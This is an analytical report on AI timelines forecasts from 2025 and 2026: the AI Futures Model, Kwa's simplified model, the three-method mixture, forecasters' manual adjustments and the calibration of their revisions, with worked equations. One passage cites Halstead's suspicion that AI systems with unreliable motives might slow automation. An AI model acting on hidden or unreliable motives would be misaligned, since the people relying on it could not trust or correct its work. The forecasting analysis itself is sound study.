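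The errors mattered more for some readers' decisions than for others. A 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is reason enough to prepare for it, and so is a 55% chance. But someone who would give up a degree or a pension at 55% and not at 30% needed a more accurate estimate than the model could provide.

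## The AI Futures Model: how far new equations moved the date

At the end of December 2025, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 timelines model with the AI Futures Model. With Lifland's central estimates, the old model had projected that a superhuman coder would arrive in January 2027. The new model projected December 2031.

The same forecaster produced both dates, for the same milestone, within nine months. Forecasts usually differ in several of these ways at once, and in the data they use. The five-year gap is therefore one of the few direct measurements of how far a timeline moves when its equations change, although some of it has other causes.

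### From effective compute to a feedback loop

The new model has 33 parameters. The AI Futures Project says that some of them rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. At the centre of the model is effective compute:

E = C × S

Training compute, C, follows a path the modeller sets in advance. Software efficiency, S, depends on research, which AI speeds up, so the simulation must calculate AI's abilities and the pace of research together, step by step.

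The model also needs a figure for how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, which the team gets from METR's time horizon trend. They first run the model with only human researchers to convert each past AI's release date into a level of effective compute. They then extend the relationship between effective compute and time horizon until the horizon reaches the length they think an Automated Coder needs, which for Lifland is 125 years of work. The model doesn't use the time horizon for anything else, so a biological anchor like Cotra's could supply the figure instead without changing the rest of the model.

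Between now and that level of effective compute, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-curve to 100%. Faster coding lets the company run more experiments, but experiments also need computing power, so extra coders help less and less. Software then improves according to

growth rate of S = R / S^q

where R is research effort and q sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting them.

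Taste matters most once AI has automated coding, because better coding then does little to offset a shortage of computing power. In the model, a researcher in the top 0.1% gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and AIs replace the researchers they overtake. An AI that can do all the coding and matches the best human's taste is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which makes human researchers unnecessary.

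From then on, AI with better taste may produce better software, which in turn produces AI with still better taste. This loop accelerates only if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and with Lifland's median inputs it doesn't. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the last, whereas in the AI 2027 model each took about 30% less time. In 38% of his simulations, however, the doublings get faster.

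### What the five years consist of

The January 2027 date comes from the simpler version of the old model, with superexponential growth. With constant doubling times, the old model gave September 2028, which narrows the gap to the new model to three and a quarter years. The team used the larger gap because the new model's central case is also superexponential. They divided that gap roughly as follows.

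| Change | Delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| New estimates for existing inputs, mostly about the time-horizon trend | 1 year | Parameter |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years | Structure, plus a coding error |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year | Mostly parameter |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year | Structure |

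The two-year item combines several changes. One is diminishing returns to research, which the old model ignored by in effect setting q to zero.

The new model's other changes greatly reduce how much AIs partway to a superhuman coder help research. The coding error that titotal's backcast exposed explains half of that reduction. The rest comes from Lifland and Jurkovic's formula for progress from today's AI to the superhuman coder, which was too optimistic about the middle stages even when coded correctly.

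The team did not say how much of the two years came from diminishing returns and how much from weaker help from intermediate AIs. Depending on the split, the coding error accounts for almost none to one of these years, and structural changes account for the other one to two. Experiment compute, a variable the old model lacked, adds another structural year, so structural changes account for two to three of the five years in total.

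The slower growth in computing power and staff is harder to classify. The new projections are input values, so by the definitions used here they are parameters. But deciding that growth will slow, instead of continuing at its current rate, resembles the choice between growth curves. If we count the slowdown as structural, the total rises to three or four years.

These figures are rounded, and they depend on one another. When AI greatly speeds up research, it shortens every later delay, so an obstacle adds less time in the old model than in the new one. Making the changes in a different order would have given a different breakdown.

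The team attributes only 0.6 years of the five-year shift to new evidence, namely that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than they predicted. They say that improvements to the modelling changed their views more than the data did. A forecaster who had kept the old equations and updated them on the year's measurements would have missed most of the shift.

The AI Futures Model's median is about five years later than the original model's. Correcting known faults in the original model had already moved Lifland's simulated median 27 months later, less than half of that shift. Replacing the equations and inputs added almost three more years.

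The old model's 80% interval, which ran to 2039, was wide enough to include the new model's date. But the probability that the superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median fell from 50% (by definition) to 9% in the new model.

The 9% is conditional on the new equations, which may be wrong too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. The five-year shift therefore measures how much the date depended on the equations, not whether the new ones made the forecast more accurate.

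Adding a missing variable also creates new inputs to estimate. Once a model includes experiments' need for computing power, the modeller must estimate how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour. The team's 90% interval for that speed-up ran from 2 to 201. The old model lacked this input, so its spread of dates did not reflect that uncertainty.

### A choice of curve as a number

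The AI 2027 model drew one of several growth curves in each run. The AI Futures Model has one adjustable curve, whose shape depends on the doubling difficulty growth factor. This factor works like the ratio r in the first worked example, where 1 meant exponential growth, but it applies to effective compute instead of time. At 0.92, a default on the model's website, each doubling of the horizon takes 8% fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the one before.

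A small calculation shows why this input matters so much. An 80% horizon of 42 minutes, METR's figure for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, is 18.4 doublings short of Lifland's 125 years. If every doubling is as hard as the first, the distance is 18.4 first doublings. At 0.92, it is

(1 − 0.92^18.4) / 0.08 = 9.8

first doublings, and the horizon becomes infinite at 12.5. Lifland's central estimate of the current doubling time was 5.5 months. If effective compute kept growing steadily, the shorter distance would take about four and a half years and the longer one nearly eight and a half.

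The full model separates the dates further because it assumes that computing power and staff will grow more slowly in later years, which further delays any milestone not reached by 2030. One user who set the factor to 1 on the website got a date of 2042 for an Automated Coder. The table shows other tests, some of which used superintelligence as the milestone, meaning AI far better than the best people at virtually all mental work.

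| Change in the factor | Other inputs | Milestone | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's test | AI Futures Model's | Automated Coder | 2028 to 2049 |
| 0.92 to 1 | Website defaults | Superintelligence | July 2034 to after 2045 |
| 0.85 to 1 | Picked to match AI 2027 | Superintelligence | December 2027 to November 2034 |
| Kokotajlo's value to 1 | Kokotajlo's | Automated Coder | 2029 to 2034 |

Thomas Kwa of METR did not endorse such a strong dependence on the time horizon, which he suspects is too poorly defined to determine the factor. His own eight-parameter model omits the time horizon.

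The shift is smaller with Kokotajlo's inputs partly because his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder needs is much shorter than Lifland's, so the factor acts on fewer doublings. The shift also depends on how fast the horizon is doubling now. If Kokotajlo used the recent doubling time of about four months, even exponential growth would give an Automated Coder in 2030, only a year later than his superexponential forecast.

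Kokotajlo leaned against treating the recent speed-up as evidence for a factor below 1, because scores on other benchmarks accelerated too, including ones that nobody expects to grow superexponentially. He thought a likelier cause was reinforcement learning, in which an AI practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Companies began scaling it up rapidly in 2024, and he expected them to run short of computing power for further increases. A short record doesn't show whether a speed-up is temporary or permanent.

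Representing the curve with a number improves on three fixed options because it lets anyone test their own view of the curve. But Kokotajlo mentioned two possibilities that drawing this factor from a wider range would not include. New methods might arrive at random and change the slope each time, or the horizon might jump to infinity on an unknown date with no smooth acceleration beforehand.

### Whether general AI has an infinite time horizon

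There is little data on the factor, so the case for a value below 1 still depends mainly on the team's argument that an AI much better than people at coding would have an infinite time horizon.

Kokotajlo defends this by defining an AI's horizon as one month if you should use the AI for coding tasks much shorter than a month and hire a person for tasks much longer. An AI that is the better choice at every length has no finite horizon, so his conclusion follows from this definition. It does not follow from METR's definition, which does not depend on how well people do.

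Critics of an infinite horizon point out that mistakes accumulate. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance each working day of making an error it can't recover from. Its chance of success falls to 80% after 22 days and to 50% after 69. Halving the daily risk doubles both horizons, so a risk that keeps halving at a steady rate produces the exponential growth in METR's trend. The horizons become infinite only if the risk falls to zero. This argument depends on treating long tasks as long chains of steps. If AI fails mainly because long tasks are harder to understand, more ability could remove the limit.

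The argument is also weaker if AIs can catch their own mistakes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AIs that keep testing and correcting their work, so that a single bad decision seldom ruins a project. It argues that on software tasks whose results are easy to check, growth in 50% horizons is already well into the superexponential phase. That is evidence for a factor below 1 on those tasks. But it also says that AIs often fail to recognise their mistakes on other kinds of work, and an AI company's coding includes both easy-to-check tasks and these other kinds.

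A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought an infinite horizon was the wrong standard. Someone who writes software for a quarter of a 40-year career does ten years of such work, so an AI that succeeded at 80% of ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. Chess programs passed the best players long ago and still have finite ratings. The commenter expected exponential growth to continue well past human level and suggested that a one-month horizon at 80% success might be enough for a superhuman coder.

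Kokotajlo called that view reasonable and said the model can express it. To do so, the user sets the factor to 1 and lowers the required horizon. With the figures above, the physicist's exponential reaches its milestone sooner than the default superexponential curve does. Going from 42 minutes to one working month takes 7.9 times as long as the first doubling, while reaching Lifland's 125 years at a factor of 0.92 takes 9.8 times as long. The two would take equally long if the physicist's requirement were just under four working months.

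Rejecting superexponential growth does not necessarily make a forecast later, because people who disagree about the curve usually disagree about the requirement too. Kokotajlo said that if he switched to an exponential, he would be changing what he means by a horizon and might need a different requirement. Tests that change only the factor, such as Kwa's, therefore probably overstate how far the date would move if a forecaster also revised the requirement to match.

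Another objection is that although the horizon will become infinite, this does not bring the Automated Coder any closer. If the horizon must rise steeply near general AI because of how researchers define it, the bend is a property of the measuring scale and gives no reason to think that AI itself will improve faster. The team answered that very long horizons are direct evidence that an AI can automate coding, so the shape of the trend helps determine how much effective compute is necessary.

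The answer works only if the forecaster knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubted that any finite horizon would correspond to one, and they had added methods that do not use the time horizon (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

### Adjustments by hand

The simulation covers the ranges of its 33 inputs. Lifland and Kokotajlo used their judgement to adjust the results for everything else, and their adjustments differed.

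Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. He moved the 90th percentile, the date by which he gives a 90% chance of arrival, from 2062 to 2085. His main reason was that the model probably had limitations and mistakes he did not know about. He also worried about training data. The model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, but companies may struggle to get enough, especially if they cannot rely fully on AI-generated data.

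An unknown mistake could make a forecast too early or too late, so moving the median in one direction needs a justification. Lifland based his adjustment on his experience with the AI 2027 model, whose dates he had also pushed later by hand. By December he thought his adjusted date for that model looked more accurate than the simulated one. He made a smaller adjustment this time because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly.

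This is a sensible use of experience, but it relies on one case. The errors found in the old model mostly made its dates too early, and titotal, who found some of them, was looking for reasons to doubt a short timeline. Someone who thought the forecast was too late might have found different errors. In Cotra's model, the largest known error made the date too late.

Later work on the AI Futures Model gives some support to Lifland, who had allowed for hidden mistakes and expected them to make predicted dates too early. The team had calibrated the model by assuming that current progress was about as fast as it would be without AI's help. As AI began to speed up research noticeably, this assumption made the predicted dates too early. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* corrected it.

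The size of the adjustment is harder to justify. A year and a half is less than a third of the shift between the old model and the new one. The adjustment would be too small if shifts that large were typical when the team rethinks its equations, but it might be about right if the new model was much sounder than the old one. Nobody had a set of comparable models and outcomes from which to estimate the usual error.

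The 23 years added at the 90th percentile have a better basis than the 18 months added at the median. When computing power and staff grow slowly, a small shortfall in ability takes many years to make up, so the same uncertainty spans more calendar time in the slow scenarios. The team also follows a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has. METR's trend began in 2019, so by that rule it supports a forecast into the early 2030s, whereas a simulation that runs to 2062 extends six years of data by 37 years.

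Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides. He gave a 9% chance that AI progress would become extremely rapid by the end of 2026, and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. He felt strongly that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, and he had private information that pointed to an earlier date. But he also wanted to err on the side of caution, and he trusted the model more than his intuition when they conflicted. These considerations roughly cancelled out at the median but left him less certain.

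His adjustment is closer to what structural uncertainty alone would justify, since doubt about the equations doesn't show whether the date should be earlier or later. Lifland's adjustment also rests on the claim that the unknown errors mostly make the date too early. The AI Futures Project later described the biggest difference between the two men's adjustments for the Automated Coder as "a pure vibes-level difference" about how quickly coding agents were improving.

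Lifland adjusted the model's date for a later milestone in the opposite direction. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reported that his median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work was January 2035, a year and a half earlier than the model's. He expected it sooner because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the wider economy, which could speed up progress once AI has automated coding. He also expected the Automated Coder later than the model did, so his interval between the two milestones was about three years shorter than the model's.

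## When differently built models agree: the eight-parameter model and the three-method mixture

Replacing the AI 2027 model moved Lifland's date for the superhuman coder by five years, and new equations accounted for two to three years of that change. Two later exercises moved dates much less. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa reduced the AI Futures Model to eight inputs and got a similar answer. In August, the AI Futures Project set its model's most disputed quantity in three different ways and got similar dates. Such results suggest that structure matters less than the critics say, provided the models differ where they might be wrong.

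### Eight inputs instead of 33

Kwa built his model and wrote it up for METR in about 15 hours. In the notation of the AI Futures Model, its two equations are

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^q

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E₅₀))

The top equation is the AI Futures Model's rule for software efficiency, S, with research effort written out in full. L is the labour of human researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. As in Davidson's model, people concentrate on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets L/(1 − f) of their labour. When AI does 99% of the tasks, that is a hundred times as much as when it does none. C is computing power, and the exponents α and ζ set how much research speeds up with more labour and more computing power.

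In the other equation, σ is again the logistic S-curve, and E₅₀ is the effective compute (C × S) at which AI can do half the tasks. With steepness v, effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v) to raise the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 73%.

| Input | Kwa's value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of tasks AI could do in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
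| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| q | 0.3 to 1 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's part of that sum, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Human labour, L | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power, C | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then ever more slowly, down to 1.25-fold a year in 2058 |

Kwa called the ranges educated guesses, which he took from other timeline models and from asking around. He gave each range a triangular distribution and sampled each independently.

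Kwa dropped the time horizon, and with it the doubling difficulty growth factor. He also dropped full automation. In the AI Futures Model, the automation curve for coding tasks has a default upper limit of 105%, so it eventually crosses 100%. Kwa's curve only approaches 100%, so people always have some work left. His model has no separate research taste skill, which removes the second feedback loop. AI output on one task also can't make up for a shortage of human work on another.

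Most of these omissions make the date later, and Kwa meant them to be conservative. But one simplification, letting computing power make up for scarce labour without limit, makes it earlier. In the AI Futures Model, each is a mild bottleneck on the other.

Kwa's median date for 99% automation of AI research is late 2032 in his summary and mid-2032 further down. With Lifland's inputs, the AI Futures Model had put the superhuman coder in December 2031. The milestones differ, since coding is only part of AI research, but a gap of a year or less is small given that Kwa's model has a quarter of the inputs.

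### Why dropping so much changes so little

A rough calculation shows what determines Kwa's date. At the start of 2026, effective compute was growing 5 × 2.6 = 13-fold a year. If AI could then do 37.5% of research tasks and 1/v was 2.85, both the midpoints of his ranges, effective compute would have to grow about 2-million-fold for AI's share of tasks to reach 99%. At 13-fold a year, that would take 5.7 years, until the autumn of 2031.

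This calculation leaves out feedback from automation, diminishing returns and the slowdown in computing power. Kwa's full simulation includes all three, and its median is only about a year later. The feedback is weak because α is small. When AI does 99% of the tasks, each remaining task gets a hundred times as much labour, which makes research only 1.6 to 5 times as fast.

The steepness of the automation curve matters far more. Across Kwa's range for 1/v, the required growth in effective compute goes from about 2,000-fold to about 2-billion-fold. At the same steady pace, this moves the date from the beginning of 2029 to the middle of 2034. In Kwa's own sensitivity analysis, too, slower automation and faster diminishing returns delay the milestone most, and the other inputs have modest effects.

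A commenter on the note for METR tested the model's structure. They first changed the research equation so that a shortage of either labour or computing power could hold up progress, a possibility economists tend to regard as crucial. This added perhaps two years to the timeline. They then switched off algorithmic progress, and the model still reached 99% automation by 2045.

Removing algorithmic progress delays the milestone by about 13 years, so the commenter went too far in concluding that the first equation hardly matters. But the experiment does show that choosing an S-curve that ends at 100% builds in the assumption that enough computing power will automate AI research without new ideas. Kwa chose this curve because it is the simplest one that stays between 0 and 1, and because it seemed natural that each step of progress should automate a constant fraction of the remaining work. A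 curve that levelled off at 95% would look much the same today but would never reach his milestone. He listed the link between effective compute and automation as one of two key uncertainties, along with the measurement of algorithmic progress.

### The claim about 2036

After trying this and other variations on the AI Futures Model, Kwa wrote that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. For him, hitting a wall meant that growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of useful new things to spend money on.

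The exception removes much of the structural uncertainty from the claim, because a forecaster who doubts the equations mostly doubts whether present trends will continue, and the claim applies only if they do.

In the model, a date after 2036 generally takes high values of both q and 1/v. Setting q to 0.9 gives a median of only 2034, and slow automation alone reaches 2036 only when 1/v exceeds 3.6. Kwa drew the two inputs independently, so few runs have high values of both. But if AI research is harder than it looks, both would probably be high for that reason, and drawing them as correlated would put more runs after 2036.

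One of the AI Futures Model's developers told Kwa that the simulation seemed to assign an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040. Kwa answered that his overall view was more uncertain and that he might need other simple models for the slower cases. In the discussion of METR's note, another commenter thought Kwa was treating the older model's wide spread of dates as a defect, when the future might really be that uncertain. Kwa replied that nobody should widen an interval artificially, and that measuring uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, avoids the poorly understood link between time horizons and automation.

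Measuring uplift would be an improvement, but in February 2026 nobody had good measurements of it. Leaving out the time horizon therefore narrowed the distribution without anyone having learned more. Kwa acknowledged that his range for uplift was a guess, and pointed out that the 125-year requirement in the AI Futures Model was a guess too.

His own argument against late dates shows how precise the guess has to be. He supposed that AI could do at most 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025, and took an uplift of 1.6x for the start of 2026 from the AI Futures Model's website. In his model, that uplift means that AI does 37.5% of the tasks. If automation keeps moving along the S-curve at that pace, it reaches 99% in late 2031. The developer then explained that the website was out of date and the figure should have been 1.8x. With 1.8x, the same calculation gives early 2030, about 20 months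 earlier.

### Three ways to locate the Automated Coder

Six months later the AI Futures Project adopted uplift too. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had relied on the time horizon alone and gave Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder as mid-2028. The August update kept the simulation and the time-horizon method but added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder needs.

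The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. The leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecaster guesses how much revenue such a company will have when it first builds an Automated Coder, and finds the index score that corresponds to that revenue. The index was rising 15 points a year, which implied tenfold annual revenue growth, but the team expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold. At sixfold, reaching any given revenue takes nearly 30% longer than at tenfold. Readers of the AI Futures Project's post distrusted this method most, because a company can sell more without getting closer to AI that works without human coders, and competition can hold revenue down while AI abilities improve.

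The uplift method is based on how fast AI's help to software engineers is growing. The model already calculated this coding uplift at every level of effective compute, using three adjustable quantities: uplift today, how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, and the level of effective compute at which AI can do them all. The other methods set that level outside the model. In the uplift method, the forecaster enters the current growth rate of uplift, and the model calculates the level that fits it.

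Each forecaster weighted the three results by judgement. All gave uplift the most weight, and in Kokotajlo's mixture it had almost exactly half.

### The uplift calculation

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also contains a simplified uplift model with three inputs. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 makes sense because an uplift of 1x means AI is no help.

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and 20x for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

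log₂(19 / 1) = 4.2 doublings

4.2 × 5 months = 21 months

That gives May 2028. The table changes one input at a time, using other figures that the team considered.

| Changed input | Doublings | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift already 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift only 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
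| Threshold of 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

Uplift has an advantage over the time horizon here because the forecast depends less on the choice of threshold and the shape of the curve. Raising the uplift threshold from 20x to 32x adds less than four months, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic's thresholds for the time horizon were more than six doublings apart. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the wait would fall from 21 months to 18. The same change brought the average date forward by more than three years in the first worked example, which had 15.6 doublings to go.

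Today's uplift is hard to know. The 1.04x is the low end of the range a METR study found, 1.04x to 1.2x, and METR thought those numbers were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The 4x is the geometric mean from an April survey of Anthropic's staff. The growth rate also comes from Anthropic surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. But the 1.25x came from a different survey and was the median among 30 heavy users of the company's coding tool. The team lengthened the resulting doubling time from two months to three and a half because the newer AI was unusually far ahead of the trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to five out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

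Output figures do not settle the matter. METR (2026) started from an eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors produce, and related it to uplift by

M = g^η / U^(η − 1)

where M is the rise in code output, g is coding uplift, U is the uplift to research as a whole, and η measures how easily code can replace other research work. METR found that its estimate of U hardly depends on η. Coding uplift depends on it heavily. If U were 2, for example, an eightfold rise in output would mean a coding uplift of 4x with η at 2, 8x with η at 1, and 32x with η at 0.5. The last figure is above Kokotajlo's threshold for an AI that matters more to a company than all its coders. Either code and other research work are not such strong complements, or coding uplift means something different in the two calculations.

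A reader of the August post questioned the threshold because an AI could make coders 20 times as fast and still produce nothing without them. In Kwa's formula, 20x means that AI does 95% of the work, but the other 5% might be impossible to automate. The reply was that AI will take over the work gradually, so uplift is a fair proxy for how much remains. That may well be right, but Kwa made the same assumption when he chose a curve that ends at 100%.

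### What the agreement is worth

All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project called this surprising and a somewhat encouraging sign that its forecasts were robust. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods had given "basically the same answer, independently", and became slightly more confident.

How much confidence three agreeing methods justify depends on how far their errors move together. Suppose k methods have errors of equal variance V, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. Then

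variance of the average = V × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

Using three methods cuts the variance to a third if their errors are uncorrelated, but doesn't reduce it at all if the errors are perfectly correlated. The table shows the cases in between.

| Correlation of errors | Independent methods that three are worth | Narrowing of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 7% |
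| 0.9 | 1.07 | 3% |

If the methods' errors had a correlation of 0.8, even a hundred methods would be worth only about 1.25 independent ones. No one can measure the correlation here, because none of the forecasts has resolved. Agreement between the methods doesn't reveal it either. Each method's error has a part that all three share and a part of its own, and subtracting one method's date from another's cancels the shared part. The three dates can therefore be within weeks of each other even if all of them are years off.

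The methods use different data: benchmark results, staff surveys and company accounts. These can be wrong in different ways, so the agreement is some evidence that no single source has badly misled the forecasters. Otherwise, the methods share nearly everything. Their results go into the same equations, with the same projections of computing power and staff, which nobody had updated since December 2025. None of them models a shortage of training data. Until August, the simulation also left out the time it takes to retrain an AI with improved algorithms, and comparing the methods would not have exposed the omission.

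The shared equations noticeably affect the date. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the uplift method gives a median of October 2027 in the full simulation, seven months earlier than in the simple extrapolation. The full simulation's typical threshold is higher, at 32x, which on its own would make the date later, but the simulation also lets automation speed up research and shortens the doubling time of uplift as the Automated Coder gets closer. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred a degree of acceleration that the most aggressive August distribution had given a probability of less than 4%, so the three methods had agreed on a model that made that pace look very unlikely.

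The same forecasters chose the inputs to both models, which is another shared source of error. The team wrote that their existing views might have subconsciously biased their choices, though they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did look at the simplified uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs. Kokotajlo said he guessed the inputs without working out the dates in his head. Even so, someone who has already forecast mid-2028 and knows roughly how fast revenue grows is likely to find a revenue threshold plausible if it fits that date.

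Kokotajlo also considered a fourth method. The team judged that the world was moving at about 75% of the speed of the AI 2027 scenario, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and he moved his forecast a month earlier to account for this. At 60% of the speed, it would arrive in early 2028. But the calculation rescales a timetable that he and his colleagues wrote in 2025, so any errors in their account of how one step leads to the next carry over to the new dates.

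Kwa's agreement with the AI Futures Model should also carry less weight, because his equation for software has the same form, his computing power after 2030 follows the older model's path, and some of his guesses came from other timeline models. His result is good evidence that the older model's date in the early 2030s does not depend on the time horizon, full automation or research taste, but it cannot test the parts of that model he kept.

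### One model, three forecasters

The authors' forecasts differed even though the methods agreed. Each author's August forecast combines the simulation with manual adjustments and assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The table gives the dates by which each author thought an Automated Coder had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving.

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
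| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians span 26 months and the late dates span 40 years, with the same equations and the same three methods. In the comments on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader noted that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for a later milestone had not converged as the milestone approached. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

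Brendan Halstead, who was publishing his own inputs for the first time, responded to the simulation in the opposite way from Kokotajlo. The simulation gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which nearly doubled the chance of arrival after January 2035. He thought the model left out some factors that pointed to earlier dates, including higher spending on computing power and early test results in which an AI matched human experts at research taste. But he also suspected that poor judgement or unreliable motives in AI systems might hold back automation even as their technical skill improved, and he expected unknown factors to cause delay on balance.

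## Forecast revisions in 2026 as a test of the stated ranges

Nobody can yet score the August forecasts or tell whether Halstead was right to widen his, because no Automated Coder has arrived. Its arrival would provide only limited evidence, because the AI Futures Project has published several intervals for the same event, so a single date would score them all, and even a well-calibrated 80% interval misses one time in five. Lifland's August range runs to October 2070, so nobody could confirm a miss on the late side for more than 40 years.

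Two weaker checks are available sooner. Forecasters revise their probabilities as evidence comes in, and if their ranges are sound, the revisions should have a certain size on average. Forecasters also make predictions about the next year or so, which can soon be compared with what happened.

### How far a calibrated forecast should move

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Let p be the probability such a forecaster gives today to a fixed event, such as an Automated Coder by the end of 2027, and let p′ be the probability they will give after the next batch of evidence. On average p′ must equal p, because a forecaster who expected to raise the figure later should raise it now. It follows that

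E[(p′ − p)²] = p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)]

since both sides work out to E[p′²] − p². The left side is the expected squared change in the probability. The quantity p(1 − p) measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no event. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and is zero at 0% and 100%. Opinions should therefore move, on average, only as much as the evidence reduces uncertainty.

Suppose p is 20%, so p(1 − p) is 0.16. The next update has a one in four chance of raising p to 50%, and otherwise it will lower p to 10%. Weighted by those odds, the average new p is still 20%. The squared changes are 0.09 and 0.01, which have a weighted average of 0.03. The new values of p(1 − p) are 0.25 and 0.09, which have a weighted average of 0.13, or 0.03 below the starting 0.16.

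Once the question resolves, p(1 − p) is zero, so the squared changes over the whole life of this forecast should add up to 0.16 on average. A jump from 20% to 50% adds 0.09. The forecaster in the example expects such a jump one time in four, so seeing one proves little. But if the forecast then fell back to 20% and rose to 50% again, the total would reach 0.27 before the question resolved.

Ranges that are too narrow tend to produce this pattern. They give events outside the range a probability close to zero, where p(1 − p) is tiny, and later evidence forces large corrections. Overreacting to news has the same effect, so the total alone is not enough to tell which is the cause.

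The rule also cannot test revisions that start from the median, because when p starts at 50%, the squared change equals the fall in p(1 − p) whatever the new value. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. By August he gave a 90% chance of arrival by April 2030. The square of this rise of about 40 percentage points is 0.16, and p(1 − p) fell by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.09. Large shifts in a median are therefore weak evidence of bad calibration, and the revisions that matter for the test are those towards outcomes the forecaster had thought unlikely.

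If a calibrated forecaster gives an event probability p, the chance that they will ever raise it to 50% or more is at most 2p, because events whose probability reaches 50% must happen at least half the time.

### Three updates, two milestones

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Most of the stated reasons concerned the model's inputs. After METR published a revised set of measurements and several new results, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

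The doubling time probably mattered much more than the requirement. With a starting horizon of 42 minutes, the website's default factor of 0.92, and steady growth in effective compute, the faster doubling time brings the date forward by about a year. Cutting the requirement to one year then brings it forward by only another two or three months.

The August update, which used a mixture of three methods, moved the dates less. In November, all the authors forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

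| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | January 2030 or later |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

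Kokotajlo's headline dates barely changed between August and November, but his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher, the harder milestone, moved at least a year earlier in under three months. Lifland's moved at least two years earlier, because his August median for the easier milestone was already January 2030.

The forecasts' assumptions also changed in August. Until then, the team's written materials implied that the forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, but some authors were assuming no slowdown. The AI Futures Project explained that the forecasts have since assumed AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. That assumption makes dates earlier without any new evidence about AI, so even the small August shift may overstate how much the evidence changed. The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, which is close enough to August's assumption for a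 fair comparison.

November's dates are not very surprising given the forecasters' own August ranges. A straight line between Lifland's 10% date and his median for the Automated Coder in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives a probability of about 19% by the end of 2027, and his probability for the harder milestone can't have been higher. Under the 2p limit, a calibrated forecaster starting at 19% would reach even odds at most 38% of the time. The same method gives 30% for Halstead, and a limit of 60%. The revisions also can't count as separate surprises, because the forecasters were reacting to the same report.

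### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic
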